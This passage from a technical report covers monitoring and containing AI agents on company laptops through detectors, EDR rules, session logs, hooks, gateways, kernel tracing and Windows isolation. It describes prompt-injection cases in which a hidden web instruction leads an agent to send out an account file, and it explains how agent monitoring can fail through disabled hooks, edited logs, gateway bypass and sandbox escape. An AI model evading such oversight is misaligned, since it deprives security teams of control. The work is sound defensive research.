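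Research systems have had some success identifying agents by the timing of their network traffic, which doesn't require a catalogue of names. One that Canale and Soulis cite achieved an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic. A score of 1 would mean no misses and no false identifications. But this approach requires a recording point on the network and models trained on each agent, and it doesn't identify the process or user responsible. It is also intrusive, since researchers in another study they cite inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's encrypted responses.

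An agent's configuration can help when its model service is unknown. Many agents read the service's address from an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. A detector can read that variable from the running process, but reading another process's memory may set off an EDR alert.

A company that already has an EDR sensor could also write a rule that flags any process that looks up a model service and then starts a command interpreter. The sensor would need to record each DNS query together with the process that made it, as Sysmon can. The rule would catch agents that run for only a few seconds, but the company would have to collect and store many more events. This approach looks like the best trade-off for such a company, although Canale and Soulis did not test it.

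### A test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested a lighter design, an open-source Windows program called Agent Detector. Once an hour, it takes a snapshot of running processes, open connections, recent DNS lookups, settings and installed software. It reports a probable agent when a process connects to a model service and has a command interpreter as a child or grandchild process. It notifies the user but doesn't block anything.

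The test covered 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents on their own (such as an MCP server running alone), and 9 harmless workloads. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real model service and regularly sent a harmless command to a command interpreter. They used an invalid key, so no model ever answered. Of the harmless workloads, three were exact twins of agents on the list, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a loop that had inherited a setting with a model service's address.

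For comparison they used a list of product names and two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flags a language runtime, such as Python or Node.js, that has an encrypted web connection and a command interpreter below it in the process tree. The broad rule drops the requirement for a language runtime. They repeated the whole test five times on one workstation and counted a case as flagged if that happened in most runs:

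| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser without starting a command interpreter. Among the real software on the workstation, the broad rule flagged Claude Code, but also the editor Visual Studio Code and the Windows file manager.

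A scan took about 154 milliseconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day. That is little enough to run the program on every laptop.

#### How quickly the evidence expires

Agent Detector's perfect score depended on scanning within seconds of each agent's start, because it sometimes relies on the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps the names it has looked up. It needs those names because many model services sit behind content-delivery networks, whose servers also carry unrelated websites, so the address alone doesn't identify the service.

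Canale and Soulis measured this limit with agents that held a connection open for six minutes. After 295 seconds, the detector could not attribute any of them. OpenAI's entries last at most 60 seconds, and in one of three repetitions the detector never attributed the OpenAI connection. An hourly scan will usually miss such an agent. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its API uses, so the detector can recognise a connection to Claude however old it is.

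Scans can also miss agents that connect only now and then. In 40 scans at random moments, the detector found one such agent 15 times. But an inventory needs to find an agent only once. If the agent worked in the same pattern all day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would find it at least once about 98% of the time. They would very probably miss an agent that runs for ten minutes a week.

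Besides the agent in WSL 2, the detector missed an agent that used an unlisted relay and a script that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. More frequent scans would help only with the script.

#### What so small a test can show

The test supports the claim that simple behavioural rules confuse agents with ordinary software, because one clear failure is enough to prove that a rule can fail. `npm install` shows that this confusion also happens outside artificial cases.

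The test can't establish a success rate for a company's laptops. It covered only 12 agents, so even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The detector also found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, the detector found 11 agents, a difference they attribute to timing.

The false-alarm figures depend even more on the choice of cases. Nine of the narrow rule's 13 alarms were correct, a precision of 0.69. Without the three twins, which the researchers built themselves, nine of ten alarms would have been correct. A real laptop runs many more harmless processes than agents, so neither figure predicts how many alarms an analyst would get.

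Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector after seeing some of the results. An early version flagged the loop with the inherited setting, and the next version missed all four agents behind content-delivery networks. Those five cases show that the corrections work, but they are no longer a fair test of how the detector handles new cases. Canale and Soulis propose a trial on real employees' laptops, which would be more informative.

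### What Microsoft Defender collects

Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, has a feature for discovering agents. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if the same person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has a single entry.

Merging all folders into one entry keeps the count sensible, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone starts Codex in the Downloads folder, which is what created the danger in the attack that Forever Security found.

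Defender finds agents by observing their activity. According to Microsoft, it lists each agent's name, version and process, the device and user, and when the agent was first detected. It also lists the process's integrity level, Windows' measure of how much privilege a program runs with.

Two especially useful configuration signals are whether the agent has automatic approval turned on, which lets it act without asking the user, and which MCP servers it is connected to. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) explains that, depending on the configuration, the server information includes a server's name and type, and its network address or the command that starts it. An analyst can then tell a desktop assistant that only summarises documents from one that can also send mail.

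#### Mapping what an agent could reach

Defender's exposure map estimates how much damage a redirected agent could do. Microsoft's published database queries show how it works. They start from the agent and find the device it runs on, then the accounts with credentials on that device, then the resources those accounts can use. One query keeps only resources that hold sensitive data or that the company using Defender has marked as critical.

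The map is less precise than it looks because it connects agents to accounts through the device. If an administrator has credentials on an intern's laptop, the queries can connect the intern's agent to everything the administrator can reach. The agent doesn't ordinarily have that access, though the connection may be a real risk. The published queries also follow accounts rather than MCP servers, so they would probably miss a database that a server opens with its own stored key.

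The map is still a good way to decide which agents to examine first. Shteinberg suggests searching for agents with automatic approval whose users have privileged access to production systems or source code. A company can turn the search into a standing rule that raises an alert when a new agent of this kind appears.

#### Coverage from June to November 2026

Shteinberg announced the discovery preview on 2 June, saying it covered more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, although Microsoft's documentation for the preview mentioned only Windows. By the end of the month, Microsoft (2026) put the total at more than 25 "local AI agents and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers". Discovery left preview on 29 October with support for more than 50 agents and MCP servers. The later totals include MCP servers, so some of the growth may not be new agents.

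ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), citing a report by the news site Dark Reading, gives the November figure as 60 types of agent on Windows, with 65 planned. The same announcements included ways to restrict unapproved agents. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) also describes a preview that adds agents built on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms to the same inventory, which helps find agents that leave no trace on a laptop.

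A longer list of products still won't include home-made scripts, so a company that relies on Defender's inventory should add its own rule for them, such as the one that combines a DNS lookup with a command interpreter. The feature also requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. According to the preview documentation, Defender's antivirus had to be in active mode too, which it normally isn't on a laptop that uses another company's antivirus.

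### What an inventory entry needs

An entry should let an analyst who has just opened an alert work out what the agent is, what it can do and whether it belongs there. No single tool described here supplies everything:

| Field | Why it matters | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| User, device and agent type | Identifies the entry | Defender or Agent Detector |
| Version and installation source | Finds the affected laptops after a tampered release | Defender for the version; a separate check for the source |
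| Process and file path | Links the entry to a process tree | The EDR sensor |
| First and last activity | Separates an agent in use from a forgotten one | Defender or Agent Detector |
| Evidence and confidence | Shows whether the entry rests on a signed program or a guess | Agent Detector |
| Automatic approval | Shows whether the agent can act without asking | Defender |
| MCP servers, with start command or address | Shows which tools the agent has | Defender |
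| Address of the model service | Makes a later change of address stand out | Agent Detector, for some agents |
| Folders where the agent starts | Reveals sessions in places like Downloads | The agent's own session log |
| Resources the user can reach | Sets the priority of an alert | Defender's exposure map |
| Approval status and a responsible person | Tells the analyst whether the agent is allowed and whom to ask | The company's own records |

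An agent's activity date may reflect a running background service rather than a person's use, so an entry should record the two separately. On the test workstation, Canale and Soulis found background services belonging to Claude Desktop and Codex that run whether or not anyone uses the applications. The Claude Desktop application had last run 18 days earlier.

For a home-made script, the version field will usually be blank, and the file path may be the script's only name. The field naming the responsible person is then the most valuable, because the author may be the only one who can explain what the script is supposed to do.

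## Recording what an agent did and what it was asked to do

An inventory can show that Claude Code is on a laptop, and an EDR sensor can show that it started a program there, but neither shows what the user asked for. If an agent opens a folder of contracts, the user may have wanted a summary, or a web page may have contained an instruction to look for contracts. The reason is in the agent's session log. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to match entries in the session log to the operating system's events.

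The session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured is an example of a record of what an agent did without a record of what it was asked to do. It contained five loops in ten seconds and 64 requests to run a program, an average of about 13 per loop, in a process tree several levels deep. In each loop, the agent started a fresh command interpreter, which ran one command and exited, and then the agent contacted the model again. An analyst could see from the command lines which programs ran and in what order, and from the connections roughly where one loop ended and the next began. But the analyst would learn nothing about the developer's request or what the model had just read.

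### Five sources

Besides operating-system events, a company has four sources of information about an agent's activity. The agent program keeps a session log on disk, and some agents can also send events as they happen, usually through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. A hook is a point in the agent's loop where an outside program can inspect, record or block the next step. A gateway is a server that the agent's traffic passes through on its way to the model or remote tools. A tracing program in the kernel can capture the agent's traffic before encryption and match it with what the agent's processes do.

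| Source | What it records | In time to block? | Main cost | If the agent program is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | Program starts, file changes, connections, and sometimes file reads | Sometimes, if the sensor recognises the action as harmful | Little, where a sensor is already installed | Reliable unless the attacker controls the kernel |
| Session log and OpenTelemetry | Tool calls and, depending on settings, prompts and results | No, they arrive seconds to an hour later | Little processing, but sensitive data to store | Unreliable, because the agent program writes them |
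| Hooks | Each tool call and, in some agents, the prompt | Yes | A small program runs at every hooked step | Unreliable, because the agent program has to call them |
| Gateway | Text sent to the model, its answers, and calls to remote tools | Yes | Every agent has to use it | Existing records are safe, but the agent can connect elsewhere |
| Kernel tracing with decrypted traffic | The model's text and the resulting system activity | Not in the research systems so far | Tasks take a few percent longer | Reliable unless the attacker controls the kernel or the agent uses encryption code the tracer doesn't cover |

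The last column describes the worst case, in which someone has altered the agent program, as with the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. In the milder case of a redirected agent, the attacker influences what the model chooses, but the agent program still works as built, so it still writes its log and calls its hooks. However, the agent acts with the user's rights, so it may be able to change its settings or edit the log.

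Hernández and Lo Prete argue for monitoring agents from the kernel mainly because an agent's own safety controls run at the same privilege level as the agent, so a manipulated agent may switch them off. That is a good reason to keep an independent record.

### Session logs and Uber's ADR Sensor

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that Uber had run for more than ten months on employees' MacBooks. Its endpoint component, the ADR Sensor, collects four things for each session:

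- the user's prompts
- the agent's reasoning, the intermediate text in which the model plans its next steps
- calls to MCP tools, in order, with their arguments and results
- the environment, meaning the configuration of MCP servers and the installed Python and JavaScript packages

The ADR Sensor works without changes to the agents. Cursor, Cline and Claude Code already store session records on the laptop, in small databases and in text files with one entry per line. The sensor reads these records, groups the entries by session, and links each prompt to the reasoning, tool calls and outcomes that followed. A separate component, the ADR Detector, then evaluates the rebuilt session.

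Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, and the agent reads the user's SSH keys and makes a web request. The prompt matters because some ordinary tasks require an agent to read a key or make a web request, but summarising a ticket requires neither.

The ADR Sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average, or less than five seconds a day. Uber's deployment grew to more than 7,200 machines and over 10,000 sessions a day, so running time is no obstacle. The delay between hourly runs is a much bigger problem. The password theft that Field Effect investigated took less than two minutes, and an hourly collector would report it half an hour late on average. At Uber, credentials that employees' agents sent outside the company had often already leaked by the time the system reported them.

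Rebuilding sessions from local files is also fragile. Anthropic's monitoring reference warns that the format of Claude Code's session transcript is internal and changes between versions, so any release can break a program that relies on it. A company that uses this method needs to check after each update that it still receives complete sessions.

### Events that the agent exports

Exported events avoid most of the delay and include identifiers that make sessions easier to rebuild. When a user submits a prompt in Claude Code, every event until the next prompt carries the same `prompt.id`, so an analyst who finds one suspicious tool call can retrieve the other events from that prompt. All events in a session share a `session.id`. Each tool call also has an identifier that hooks receive, so an analyst can match records from the two sources exactly.

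The events also record how an action was approved. Anthropic's reference distinguishes a user's one-time approval from a decision by a hook or by the configuration. The configuration category covers company policy, the user's own rules and actions that Claude Code treats as safe, and the event doesn't indicate which applied. Cowork exports a similar stream, which Anthropic's guide says also includes a shared `prompt.id` and a record of human approvals. Companies on an Enterprise plan can also retrieve full Cowork transcripts from Anthropic on request.

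Claude Code's export is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, it still omits the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls unless further settings include them. Without those settings, an analyst would learn that the agent ran a shell command at 10:02 and that it succeeded, but not what the command was. Including this content makes the events far more useful in an investigation, but the collector then holds sensitive text that needs protection.

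Claude Code sends logs every five seconds by default. According to Anthropic's telemetry guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the program keeps running without a visible error if it can't reach the collector, and the events are lost. Events still waiting to be sent are also lost if something kills the process. A responder who kills a suspicious agent may therefore lose the telemetry from its last few seconds, which is probably the most useful part, so the session log on disk is worth copying.

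Administrators can lock the address where Claude Code sends its events so that a developer's settings can't redirect them. But a developer can still turn off a type of event unless the administrator also locks the setting that controls it. A company that locks only the address could lose events without any sign of an attack.

### Hooks

Hooks are the most direct way to act before a tool call runs. Anthropic's hooks reference explains the mechanism with a rule against destructive deletion:

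1. The model requests the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.
2. Claude Code looks for hooks registered for shell commands. This one has a further condition, that the command uses `rm`.
3. Claude Code starts the hook's program and passes it a structured description of the call.
4. The program finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns a decision to deny it.
5. Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason.

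If a hook returns nothing, the normal permission checks still determine whether the action is allowed. The filter in step 2 is only a best-effort match, and Anthropic recommends the permission system for anything a company wants to forbid outright.

#### Hooks that only record

*13 million tool calls* describes a 280-line script that Elastic, a search and security software company, wrote for Cursor. The script approves and logs every action. Cursor pauses some actions until the script responds, so the script sends its approval before writing the log entry. If logging fails, an entry is lost but the developer isn't delayed.

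Cursor also lets an action proceed if a hook crashes, unless an administrator sets it to block the action instead. This default suits a hook that records actions, but a hook meant to stop theft should normally block when it fails, even though a bug could then stop people from working.

In the first two months after the rollout in May, Elastic recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. EDR sensors often don't record file reads, so hooks capture much of the activity that those sensors can miss. Elastic also found more than 300 different MCP servers in use, 86% of them by only one or two people, which suggests that asking people what they used would have missed most of the servers.

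Cursor reads its hook configuration only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment looked successful on every machine while no events arrived. Elastic had to prompt users to restart the editor.

#### Prompts, credentials and tampering

Elastic's script records an agent's actions in detail but deliberately leaves out prompts, file contents and the model's answers, which made it easier to explain to engineers. Claude Code has a hook that runs when the user submits a prompt, so a company can also record what the agent was asked to do.

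Uber uses hooks in Cursor and Claude Code to scan each prompt for passwords and other secrets before it leaves the laptop. The scan looks for known patterns and for strings random enough to be a key. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 distinct credentials the scan flagged were genuine, a precision of 97.2%. They don't report how many the scan missed. They also found that simple checks of this kind fail when the defender has to understand what a tool does or what the company's policy allows.

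Hooks run with the user's own permissions, as Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove its hook configuration or edit the script. It therefore recommends investigating when hook events stop on a laptop that is still active and that the inventory lists as having Cursor. Claude Code partly protects against tampering by letting administrators allow only the hooks they manage, which users can't disable from their own settings.

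### Gateways between agent and model

A gateway on the connection to the model receives the whole exchange that Bolin describes, including each tool call before the agent program carries it out, so it can block the action. It keeps its records where the agent can't edit them.

Li and colleagues rejected gateways as their main source of data. They argue that a gateway requires changes to the agent programs, doesn't work with streaming responses (answers that arrive piece by piece), and misses context such as installed packages and the configuration of local servers. The last objection is the strongest, because an agent exchanges messages directly with a local MCP server, so a gateway on the network never receives those calls. For gateways that carry only tool calls, they suggest that each call include the prompt and reasoning that led to it.

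Anthropic's monitoring reference describes gateways that stream responses to Claude Code, so the streaming objection is too broad. A harder problem is making sure every agent uses the gateway. For example, the planted file in Forever Security's test of Claude Code would have made the agent's requests bypass a company's gateway. An EDR sensor can help by raising an alarm when an agent connects to anything other than the gateway.

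### AgentSight: kernel tracing joined to decrypted traffic

An agent's traffic is encrypted on the network, but the agent program holds the plain text just before it encrypts a request and just after it decrypts an answer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads the text at those two points to record what passes between agent and model, without changing the agent or relying on its cooperation.

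AgentSight uses eBPF for two sets of probes. One attaches to the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving, and captures prompts and answers. The other records program starts, file openings and connections in the kernel, and keeps only those of the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then joins the two streams with three signals:

- the process tree, which links a child process to the agent that started it
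- time, since an action that follows a model's answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds probably results from it
- matching text, such as a file name or web address that appears both in the answer and in the system call

A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks with and without AgentSight, and found that it added 2.9% on average. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later repeated the measurement on another machine and added a tracer of their own, AgentLoupe, which also follows files from one process to another:

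| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These figures are averages of three runs in the first test and five in the second, and differences of a percentage point or two are probably noise. In the second test, the machine compiled slightly faster with one configuration of AgentLoupe than with no monitoring. A delay of a few percent is hard to notice when the agent spends much of its time waiting for a model. Both groups tested on Linux, however, so the results don't measure the slowdown on a company's Windows or Mac laptops.

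The three case studies in *AgentSight* are more useful for showing how the method works than for measuring how well it works. In the first, the researchers asked an agent to build a small program. The project's README file led to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent an outside server a system file that lists the machine's accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and kept the whole chain of events from the web page to the transfer. The second model flagged the actions as not fitting the stated goal.

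In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and in the third, a team of six agents delayed one another by locking files. Neither case was an attack. One detected attack, with no count of false alarms on ordinary sessions, is weak evidence of how often the second model would be right in daily use.

### Joining events to a session

A company without AgentSight can make much the same join from records it already has. Suppose an employee asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests, and the laptop has an EDR sensor with ordinary settings:

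| Time | Session log | EDR sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:09.1 | The session starts | Claude Code starts, then starts a local MCP server |
| 10:02:11.0 | The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests | Nothing |
| 10:02:14.2 | Tool call: run `npm test` | 0.1 seconds later, Claude Code starts a shell with `npm test` in its command line |
| 10:02:14.9 | Nothing | The shell's child process starts Node.js |
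| 10:02:21.9 | Tool call: read `price.js` | Nothing |
| 10:02:25.4 | Tool call: edit `price.js` | 0.1 seconds later, Claude Code modifies `price.js` |
| 10:02:40.0 | Nothing | The MCP server connects to an unfamiliar address |

The analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Find the Claude Code process and collect everything below it in the process tree. This leaves out the employee's editor, browser and other programs.
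2. Pair that process with a session log by its start time and working folder. If the employee has two sessions open in two terminals, the tree keeps them apart.
3. For each tool call, look for activity in the next half second, and check that the command or file name matches.
4. Assign everything below a matched shell to the same tool call. Node.js belongs to `npm test` although it started 0.7 seconds after the call.
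5. Examine what is left over.

Records that have no match in the other log deserve the most attention, especially system events without a tool call. A tool call without a system event is usually harmless, like the file read at 10:02:21.9. Among the unmatched system events, the MCP server's start is easy to explain, because the agent launches its servers at the beginning of a session, but the server's connection at 10:02:40.0 has no obvious explanation. The server may be checking for updates or doing something nobody asked for, and an analyst can't tell which from the session log.

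Precise timestamps matter. Elastic's published sample log entry gives the time in whole seconds, which is too coarse for a half-second window. In Hernández and Lo Prete's captured session, a loop took two seconds on average, so timestamps in whole seconds would barely separate one loop from the next. If an agent ran several commands at once, its activity would be even harder to separate.

Identifiers, where they exist, are better than timestamps for matching records. When its tracing feature is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable that identifies the tool call that ran it. A sensor that recorded this variable at process start could use it to join its record of the process to the agent's record of the tool call.

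#### Background and scheduled jobs

Suppose the agent starts a test server that keeps running in the background, and an hour later the server does something that isn't close in time to any tool call. The process tree still connects the server to the agent, so the analyst can identify the session and, from the shell that started the server, probably the tool call that launched it. But the analyst can't assume that the later action was part of the request.

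A scheduled job is harder to trace to the agent, because the operating system's scheduler starts it and it doesn't appear below the agent in the process tree. In one test by Bao and colleagues, an agent wrote a script and a schedule entry, and the scheduler ran the script after the agent had finished. AgentLoupe traced the script back to the request that produced it by labelling files as well as processes. It creates a label for each prompt the agent receives. Any process the agent starts inherits the label, as does any file a labelled process writes and any program that later opens or runs that file.

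In a second test, the same labels connected two sessions. An agent in the first session wrote an instruction into an AGENTS.md file, and another agent in the second session read the file and followed the instruction. This link would be valuable in a case like the planted file in the Downloads folder, but only if whatever wrote the file had a label.

Bao and colleagues write that AgentSight can't follow either case. This is a reasonable conclusion, since AgentSight follows only the agent's process tree and a short time window, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Agent-Warden*, saying only that the AgentSight paper doesn't describe such a mechanism. Their system tracks processes and files in a similar way, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't read prompts, so an analyst would still need the session log to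 learn what the user had asked for.

Labels can also spread too far. A backup program reads nearly every file on the disk, so it would soon pick up an agent's label and pass it on to whatever it writes. AgentLoupe limits this with expiry times and lists of paths to ignore, but its developers haven't measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

#### Shared browsers and agents that click

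If an agent works through the employee's own browser, the browser was probably running before the session began, so it isn't the agent's child process. Its network connections also look the same whether the agent or the employee opened the page. A tracer that follows connections between processes could label the browser when the agent first sends it a command, but from then on it might attribute the employee's own browsing to the agent. Giving the agent a separate browser profile that runs as its own process would solve most of this, because the sensor could then tell the agent's browsing from the employee's.

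An agent that clicks and types can leave even less to match. It may never start a command interpreter, which is also why Canale and Soulis's behavioural rules missed one such agent. When the agent presses "Send" in a mail program, the mail program sends the message, as it would for the employee. The session log may record only a click and its position on the screen. To learn what was at that position, the analyst needs a screenshot from the session or a record from the service that received the message.

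### What cloud and account logs add

Mail, file-sharing and business systems record the result of an action however the agent performed it. For example, a file service logs the same change whether the agent shared a folder by clicking, using a browser or calling an MCP server. The service keeps its log outside the laptop, where a redirected agent or a tampered agent program normally can't alter it. XDR is therefore especially valuable for agents that leave the fewest records on the laptop.

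The join to the session is weaker because it usually relies on matching the account and the time. If the employee and the agent are both using email at 10:15, the mail service's log doesn't show which of them took an action unless the agent has its own account.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, measured how much an investigation loses when it has only one kind of record. They reconstructed intrusions from published reports, surrounded them with normal activity, and decided in advance which log records would be enough to establish each of the attacker's actions. In the ten scenarios of their main study, they then removed records and counted how many actions an investigator could still establish:

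| Records available | Actions an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| All records | 97.3% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |

For 25.3% of the actions, either endpoint records or network records were enough on their own. Adding the percentages for the two kinds and subtracting this overlap gives 85.3 + 37.3 − 25.3 = 97.3%, the same as the result for all records. So no action in the study required combining an endpoint record with a network record. The network records covered another 12% of all actions, which the endpoint records missed entirely.

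These results support starting with endpoint data and adding other sources to fill its gaps. They don't show how much cloud or account logs help, because no condition tested those logs separately. The attacks were also conventional intrusions, in which the attacker's programs left traces on the machines. When a redirected agent works through a mail server or a browser, the endpoint would probably hold less of the evidence and the account logs more.

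Keeping records long enough mattered more than having network records. When Wang and colleagues kept endpoint records for only eight hours and other records for four to six hours, an investigator could establish just 65.3% of the actions. Few companies delete their logs that quickly, but an instruction file can sit in a folder for weeks before an agent reads it.

An investigator can also miss the relevant records even when the logs are complete. Wang and colleagues gave the cases to eleven language models, which could search the logs freely. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the actions that the available records could have established, but cited enough in their reports to establish only 25.0%.

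## Giving agents their own accounts and limits

Investigators have to match session logs to system events largely because the agent and the employee share an account. When a program starts, Windows gives it an access token, which records the account it runs under and that account's rights. An agent gets its token from the employee who starts it, and each command the agent runs gets a copy of that token.

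Windows compares a process's access token with a file's access control list, which sets out what each account may do with the file. Sensors also record the account name from the token in their events. An agent with the employee's token can therefore open any file the employee can, and its actions are recorded under the employee's name. The process tree often separates a coding agent's commands from the employee's, but it can't separate an agent's clicks in Excel from the employee's.

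### One event, recorded both ways

Suppose Maria's desktop agent opens a salary spreadsheet by double-clicking it. The entries below are invented, but the fields are ones that Sysmon includes in a process-start event:

| Field | The agent uses Maria's account | The agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:15:02 | 10:15:02 |
| Program | `EXCEL.EXE` | `EXCEL.EXE` |
| File in the command line | `C:\Users\maria\Documents\salaries.xlsx` | `C:\Users\maria\Documents\salaries.xlsx` |
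| Parent | `explorer.exe` | `explorer.exe` |
| User | `LAPTOP\maria` | `LAPTOP\agent01` |
| Windows session | 1, Maria's desktop | 3, the agent's desktop |

The middle column would be identical if Maria had opened the file herself.

The separate account also changes the permission check. Excel can open the file for the agent only if the file's access control list includes `agent01`, so Maria can share a folder of invoices with the agent without giving it access to the salary list.

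Alerts can then be more specific. A rule can fire when any agent account opens a salary file, but not when Maria opens one for her job. A responder can also disable `agent01` while Maria keeps working.

A local account only helps on the laptop, though. If the agent sends a message from Maria's mailbox, the mail service still records Maria as the sender.

### The agent workspace of late 2025

Microsoft announced agent accounts in October 2025 together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a user's applications. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent runs under a separate standard account, which has no administrator rights. Users can share files with it as they would with a relative who has an account on the same PC.

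The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. In the preview described in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), once an administrator had turned the feature on, the agent could read and write six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By December, newer preview builds required the user's permission first, which could be set for each agent to always, ask every time or never. The setting covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help with photographs must also give the agent access to Documents.

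These limits would keep the agent away from SSH keys, which are normally stored elsewhere in the profile, but not from a file planted in Downloads, like the one Forever Security found. The agent could also use any application installed for all users and any folder open to every account on the machine. Microsoft doesn't describe any limits on network connections.

Windows also runs MCP servers inside the workspace by default if their developers have registered them with the system. A Microsoft proxy between the agent and these servers handles consent and auditing, so it covers the local calls that a network gateway misses.

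The preview left profiles for agent accounts on some company laptops after the agent had finished, and an analyst could easily mistake one for an account that an intruder had created.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

The workspace was made for agents that operate a desktop, and most coding agents don't. In June 2026 Microsoft published an early version of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), open-source software that developers can build into agents of many kinds. A developer or administrator writes a policy specifying which files and network destinations a program may use, and whether it may use the clipboard or display. MXC translates the policy into the operating system's own controls and starts the program under them, so the program stays contained whatever the model outputs.

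*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the finished version, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's files but only read the production server's configuration. If the model tries to edit the configuration as the quickest solution, the container should block the edit.

The policy covers only what runs inside the container. A developer can put the whole agent in the container or just the code and tools it runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) gives GitHub Copilot CLI as an example of an agent that runs the code it generates in a container. If an agent's built-in file reader runs outside the container, the policy doesn't restrict it, so a company should ask which parts of each agent run inside.

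The main options on Windows separate different things:

| Option | Separated from the user | Still shared | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Account, desktop, most of the user's profile | Six folders if the user agrees, common applications, the network | Agents that click through applications |
| MXC process isolation | Files and network destinations outside the policy, plus clipboard, desktop and input where the policy restricts them | The user's account and Windows session | Coding agents that need quick responses |
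| MXC session isolation | Account, desktop, clipboard, input devices, the user's files | Folders the user shares, and possibly whatever every account can open | Agents that run for hours alongside the user |
| Linux container | Most of the Windows file system, and the network if the policy blocks it | Folders that the policy makes available | Agents built on Linux tools |
| Micro-VM | The operating system itself | Files that the policy makes available | Sensitive data and untrusted code |
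| Windows 365 for Agents | The whole computer | Any company services the agent signs in to | Large numbers of centrally managed agents |

#### Process isolation

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code of the June preview. With the Windows controls that were standard at the time, MXC starts a contained process as follows:

1. **Identity.** Windows creates an identifier for the container, which starts with almost no access.
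2. **Files and network.** MXC grants that identifier the paths in the policy. Firewall rules tied to the same identifier restrict the container's traffic without affecting the rest of the laptop.
3. **Environment.** The process gets a fresh set of environment variables, so it doesn't inherit any passwords or keys stored in the parent's.
4. **Screen and input.** Windows creates the process in a suspended state. MXC then attaches limits on reading the clipboard, switching desktops and sending keystrokes to other programs.
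5. **Start.** Windows lets the process run, with the limits already in force.

If Windows lacks the newer controls, MXC grants file access by adding entries to the access control lists of the user's real files, then removes those entries afterwards. A crash can leave entries behind, so MXC checks for them the next time it starts.

The contained process still runs in Maria's session under her account, so the "User" field in the example would still show `LAPTOP\maria`. The container's identifier could distinguish her actions from the agent's, but only if the sensor records it.

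#### Session isolation

With session isolation, Windows creates a new account for the agent, runs the agent under it, and removes it at the end. Microsoft says Windows attributes everything done in the session to that account. Holmwood found that the agent loses access to the user's profile, personal registry settings, encrypted secrets and login token. The agent can use the user's folders only if MXC shares them explicitly.

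Sharing a folder also shares everything inside it, so the June code ignored requests to share a whole drive or the Windows folder. A comment in the code describes this filter as an emergency measure. Holmwood couldn't determine how much else the account could reach, because that depended on a part of Windows that Microsoft had not yet released. The code set no network limits when it started a process in the session.

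A temporary account may no longer exist by the time an analyst opens an alert about it, so the company needs a lasting record of which employee and which agent it belonged to. Many companies also treat a new local account as a sign of intrusion, and they will now need to make an exception for agents' temporary accounts.

Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first. That presumably excludes agents that click on a desktop, which are the ones that most need separate accounts.

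#### Stronger boundaries and less visibility

Process and session isolation both depend on Windows, so a flaw in Windows could let contained code escape. Microsoft cites research on models' growing ability to escape such sandboxes as a reason to add micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines isolated by the processor's hardware. In one of the two kinds of micro-VM that Holmwood examined, the code works on copies of the user's files, and MXC copies the changes back only after a normal exit. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes a further step, which moves the agent off the laptop and onto an on-demand cloud PC with its own managed identity.

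A stronger boundary also hides more from the laptop's sensor. A micro-VM or a Linux container on Windows creates the same blind spot as WSL 2, so a company that uses either will need to record events inside the virtual machine too.

### What had shipped by December 2026

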